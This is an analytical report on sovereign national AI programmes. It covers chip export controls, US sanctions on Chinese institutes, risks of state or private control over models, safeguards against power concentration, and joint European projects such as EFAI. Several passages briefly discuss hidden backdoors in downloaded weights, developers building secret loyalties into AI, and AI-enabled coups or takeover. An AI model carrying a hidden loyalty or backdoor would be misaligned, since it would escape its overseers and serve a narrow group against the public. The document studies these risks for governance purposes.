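In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy American AI chips almost freely and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. South Korea was one of the 18, but Switzerland, Poland and Luxembourg were not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it. The limit would have left room for a training run like Apertus's, which used 4,096 chips, but the episode showed that friendly countries could lose easy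 access to American chips within months.

Chips that a country has already installed would keep working after an export ban. Nvidia says it does not build remote off switches into them, although some members of Congress want exported chips to report their location. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on what stops and on what the country already has:

| What stops | Country that rents a foreign service | Country with foreign open weights on its own chips | Country with a national model on its own chips |
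|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted services | Loses the model | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| New open weights from abroad | Unaffected | Keeps the last version it downloaded | Can train a new version |
| New chips | Unaffected at first | Runs the model until the chips wear out | Runs the model until the chips wear out, but may be unable to train a much larger one |

The last two columns differ mainly when foreign developers stop releasing weights. They can stop at any time, but nobody can take back copies already downloaded. Even a model with 750 billion weights takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so a ministry could store several of the best ones on a few ordinary hard drives. The ministry would also need enough chips to run them and staff who had practised switching to them.

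Stored weights become outdated, and a country that wants to keep them current needs engineers who can continue the training. Engineers can learn much of this by adapting foreign models, as Singapore's programme shows. Training from scratch also gives them experience of the earlier stages and avoids the risk of a hidden backdoor in someone else's weights. These advantages are a small part of the insurance, most of which comes from having domestic chips and any good set of weights.

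Singh and Sengupta offer a formal way to think about how far a country should rely on others. They let openness, O, run from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1 (full participation in international networks). Openness brings a benefit of g ln(1 + kO), which grows ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of pO. If α is the weight that a government gives to sovereignty and λ its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is

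O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A government that becomes twice as afraid of a cut-off should halve the first term, which may still leave it fairly open. The result supports their general view that countries should manage their dependence instead of trying to end it. But in these equations, exposure costs the same whether or not a country has a model of its own. The formula therefore can't tell a finance ministry how much protection a national model would buy.

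### Who is racing whom

Most national programmes are too small to give the leading labs another reason to hurry and neglect safety, although President Macron, according to Hürriyet Daily News, closed the Paris conference by saying that Europeans could win "this race". Even if each of the 10,000 chips South Korea plans to buy did the work of ten H100s, the total would be about 6 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The Korean ministry hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models, so a successful release would add little to what people can already download.

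South Korea's reasons show that the pressure runs mostly from American labs to national programmes. Nam reports that the ministry considered whether to aim for a mid-tier model or one that could compete with the world's best, and chose the harder target after the preview of Claude Mythos. The ministry also stated that national security was one purpose of the programme. An American lab's progress therefore helped start a Korean programme within six months. There is no comparable evidence that an American lab has sped up because of South Korea, Switzerland or India.

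State programmes can still speed up competition at the frontier indirectly by training people, as Wu Dao did for Chinese start-ups. This training mattered more for that competition than Wu Dao's own models. A Korean programme that trains several hundred engineers could have a similar effect, although companies would probably have trained some of them anyway.

A state project at the frontier would be more dangerous. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the commission's recommendation as a sign that the American government may want much more control over the technology.

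*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if the United States merged its leading AGI projects. Combining their chips could speed up American development and lengthen the lead over China. A longer lead would allow the project to slow down later, when its systems became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects, or try to delay the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project would also be more bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

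Forethought can't tell whether the merger would make the race between the two countries better or worse. The question hardly applies to the national programmes in Switzerland or India, which have no lead to extend. It would apply to China if the government followed Zhang Yunquan's advice and pooled the country's chips for a "sovereign-level" model. American officials would probably treat that as a reason to do the same.

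### American sanctions and Chinese military research

The United States treats some of China's state-backed institutes as military rivals. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the institute American goods, software or technology. The department said BAAI was developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but the listing notice gave little evidence that outsiders could check. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis and asked the department to withdraw it.

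The public evidence about Peng Cheng Laboratory, which is also on the list, is more specific. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* reports that the lab runs one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attacks and defences. Analysts believe the Chinese army uses it to rehearse offensive operations. Fang Binxing, who designed China's internet censorship system and was behind the range, has called for AI that makes cyberattacks more adaptable and harder to detect. MERICS also counts around 410 scientists at the lab in fields it considers likely to help military programmes, such as networks for unmanned vehicles.

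This is a good reason to be careful about working with the lab on cybersecurity, but the evidence is weaker for its language models. A method for generating text can help with propaganda, as MERICS suggests, or with customer service, and a researcher's field does not show who uses the results. American labs and universities also do defence work, but in China the same state-backed body may run a military training range, provide computing power for companies' models and help write technical standards. A foreign partner therefore can't easily help with one of these activities without helping the others.

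US sanctions have not stopped Chinese developers from producing strong models. The US added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, and the company's later GLM-5.3 became one of the most widely hosted open-weight models. The list restricts what a company can buy from America but has little effect on who can download the company's weights. Nobody knows how much better Zhipu's models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips.

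Sanctions were meant to hinder this work, but each new restriction also gives Chinese developers another reason to use BAAI's FlagOS, which makes it easier to switch between Chinese chips. The 2021 warning of a blockade was mostly about an interface, but it now describes BAAI's own position fairly well.

Sanctions on these institutes also harm research abroad. Peng Cheng's scientists co-wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022, according to MERICS. Some of that cooperation was probably unwise. But BAAI has hosted meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI, and Western universities may now hesitate to send people to such meetings. Governments could make clear that a sanctioned institute's staff may still discuss safety with foreign researchers.

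### When the state owns the model

A model that protects a country from foreign pressure can make the country's citizens more dependent on their government. If ministries, schools and courts all use a service that the state hosts, officials can deny a user access, read prompts or change the answers. They could cut off a critical newspaper, for example, or learn what an opposition party's lawyers are preparing.

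Such abuses would more likely grow slowly than begin with a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of AI-equipped states, cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders gradually extending their powers than through coups. The study also explains that rulers have long needed armies and police but feared them. AI makes the state more capable but also makes its leaders depend on the people and companies that run the systems.

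A separate literature covers sudden seizures of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that plotters have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that protection. A head of government could commission AI systems that obey no one else, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's.

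No current national model comes close to making this possible. Upstage's model, the best from the Korean finalists, completed none of the jobs in a recent test of computer work. The argument applies to the much stronger systems that South Korea and others say they want, and safeguards are easier to write into a programme before such a system exists.

A private lab could also hold this kind of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may use advanced AI internally to gain abilities that normally belong to states, such as intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without democratic checks. It distinguishes between a deliberate coup and a gradual shift in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for critical operations. The gradual shift could happen without anyone intending to take power. A minister who misuses a national model has to face parliament, an auditor and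 eventually the voters, whereas a company's managers answer mainly to its owners and to regulators who may depend on its products.

Yet a private supplier can sometimes restrain a government. In February 2026 the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company has challenged the decision in court, with mixed results. Grogan sees the dispute as a reason for governments to hold the weights themselves. Someone worried about coups could draw the opposite lesson, since a supplier that can refuse is one of the few outside checks on how leaders use AI. The government could answer that nobody elected Anthropic's managers to make defence policy. Both points are sound, so neither party alone should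 decide how the government uses AI.

### Safeguards against a single owner

Forethought thinks that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it is very uncertain about this. A single project would have no competitor to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the president. Hidden loyalties would be harder to find because fewer independent experts would know how to look for them.

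A national base model has these effects only if the state makes it the sole option. Dutch municipalities that try GPT-NL can still buy an American service or install Apertus. The simplest safeguard is to let public bodies choose and to keep foreign and private models legal for everybody else. Allowing this choice reduces the demand that would help the national model survive, so a ministry under pressure to show results may be tempted to make its use compulsory.

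Forethought suggests other limits for a sole project. Many companies could fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them. The project could be required to publish what its systems can do and what risks it has found. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. But a government that can make these rules can later repeal or ignore any of them.

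Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. Once universities, newspapers and foreign companies have copies, a later government can't restore its monopoly on that version. Nobody can recall an open model, which is a drawback if the model is dangerous but an advantage here. A government could still keep later versions to itself, so a law could require the programme to deposit each new one with several independent institutions.

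Dividing control among institutions does not help if one of them can still block everything. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a "hitting-set" problem. List every way to restore a service after someone has seized it, along with the institutions that each way needs. A hitting set is a group of institutions that includes at least one from every way, so plotters who control that group can block them all. Suppose a country has three ways to restore its national model:

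| | Original plan | Safer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at the national computing centre | Ministry and computing centre | Ministry and computing centre |
| Restart at a university | Ministry and university | Parliament and university |
| Restart at a telecoms company | Ministry and telecoms company | Supreme court and telecoms company |

The original plan divides the chips among three separate bodies, but each needs the ministry's approval, so whoever controls the ministry can block all three. Under the safer plan, plotters would need to control at least three institutions. The test is easy to apply to real programmes. It should also include shared suppliers, because three data centres that use the same login system can all fail because of it.

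### A CERN, an Airbus or a treaty

Some people hope to solve the problems of cost and control by having several countries own a project jointly. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members contribute according to their national income, each has one vote, and the laboratory publishes its results. A European association of AI researchers, now called CAIRNE, has campaigned for a "CERN for AI" since 2018. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed plan for one that would cost more than €30 billion in its first three years.

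Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" want a company that sells products. France and West Germany set up Airbus in 1970, with government loans and factories in several countries, because no European manufacturer could compete with Boeing on its own. The comparison is imperfect because airlines wanted a second supplier of large aircraft, while AI customers already have a dozen suppliers, some of which give their models away.

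Small and mid-sized powers outside the EU are also interested. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos that Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud companies. This is a political aim, and producing a model would require a budget and a laboratory.

More ambitious plans cover AGI itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, if AI then improved quickly enough. It also lists less dramatic outcomes, such as competitors soon catching up. If the danger is real, it matters greatly whether one country or many controls the project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty in plain English, although its author does not plan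 to develop the idea further.

How much the smaller members gained would depend on the voting rules. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), also of Forethought, use the example of Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964. It allocated votes by investment, so the United States began with about 61 percent. Such an arrangement might persuade a leading country to join, but it would leave the other members with little power to stop that country. Equal votes, as at CERN, would protect the other members better, so the United States would be unlikely to accept them.

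### What Europe has started

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned joint laboratory, with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as combining public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory is to be a non-profit, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

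Other European schemes share different things. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for very large computing centres, and Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports on an industrial programme called IPCEI-AI. Set beside OpenEuroLLM, they look like this:

| Project | Participants | Planned money | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 institutions | €37.4 million | Fully open language models |
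| EFAI | 7 states and the Commission | Over €1 billion | A research laboratory |
| AI gigafactories | The EU | €10 billion | Computing centres |
| IPCEI-AI | 19 EU states | Over €10 billion | Industrial AI technology |

The only project in the table designed from the start to produce a shared base model has by far the least money. EFAI may produce one later, but Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes EFAI's task as research into new designs, such as models of the physical world. That may be a better use of a limited budget than copying what private labs do. The private commitments of €160 million a year would cover less than a day and a half of OpenAI's expected computing costs for 2026.

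The public computing time could be worth much more. Le Fil IA, which publishes AI-written articles without human review, mentions 100 million GPU-hours a year. That would be enough for about 16 training runs like the original Apertus and would require about 11,400 chips running continuously, slightly more than the Swiss supercomputer Alps has in total. If the figure is right, the founding states will have to add chips or take a lot of computing time from other scientists.

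### Speed, theft and control

Joint projects tend to be slow. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. A laboratory can tolerate that delay when nobody else is building a similar machine, but an AI model may be out of date a few months after its release. EFAI has only seven founding states, which should help, and it could move faster still if they leave technical decisions to the laboratory's director. But countries that pay for a project usually want a site or contracts in return, and each such promise makes the project harder to run.

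Model weights may also be easier to steal from a shared project, although it would have government help to protect them. A RAND Corporation study, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that without such help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their weights. Forethought adds that a single project has fewer security systems to defend than several would, but would attract more serious attacks and might be no safer because it had so many staff and buildings.

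Giving every member a copy of the model makes theft more likely. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of theft in a year and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one of seven copies is 1 − 0.99⁷, or nearly 7 percent. Keeping a single copy avoids the added risk, but the country that hosts it could then cut off the other six, the danger they joined to avoid.

Members can also fall out. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and hundreds of scientists lost access. Russia was never a full member, but a future EFAI member could face similar treatment after an election or a conflict. A founding agreement should therefore settle who holds the weights, who can suspend a member and whether a suspended member keeps what it has already received.

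Publishing the weights would solve most of these problems for an ordinary research model, because nobody would need to steal them and an expelled member could download a copy. American and Chinese companies could also download them, which taxpayers in seven countries might resent, although European developers have used American and Chinese weights for years.
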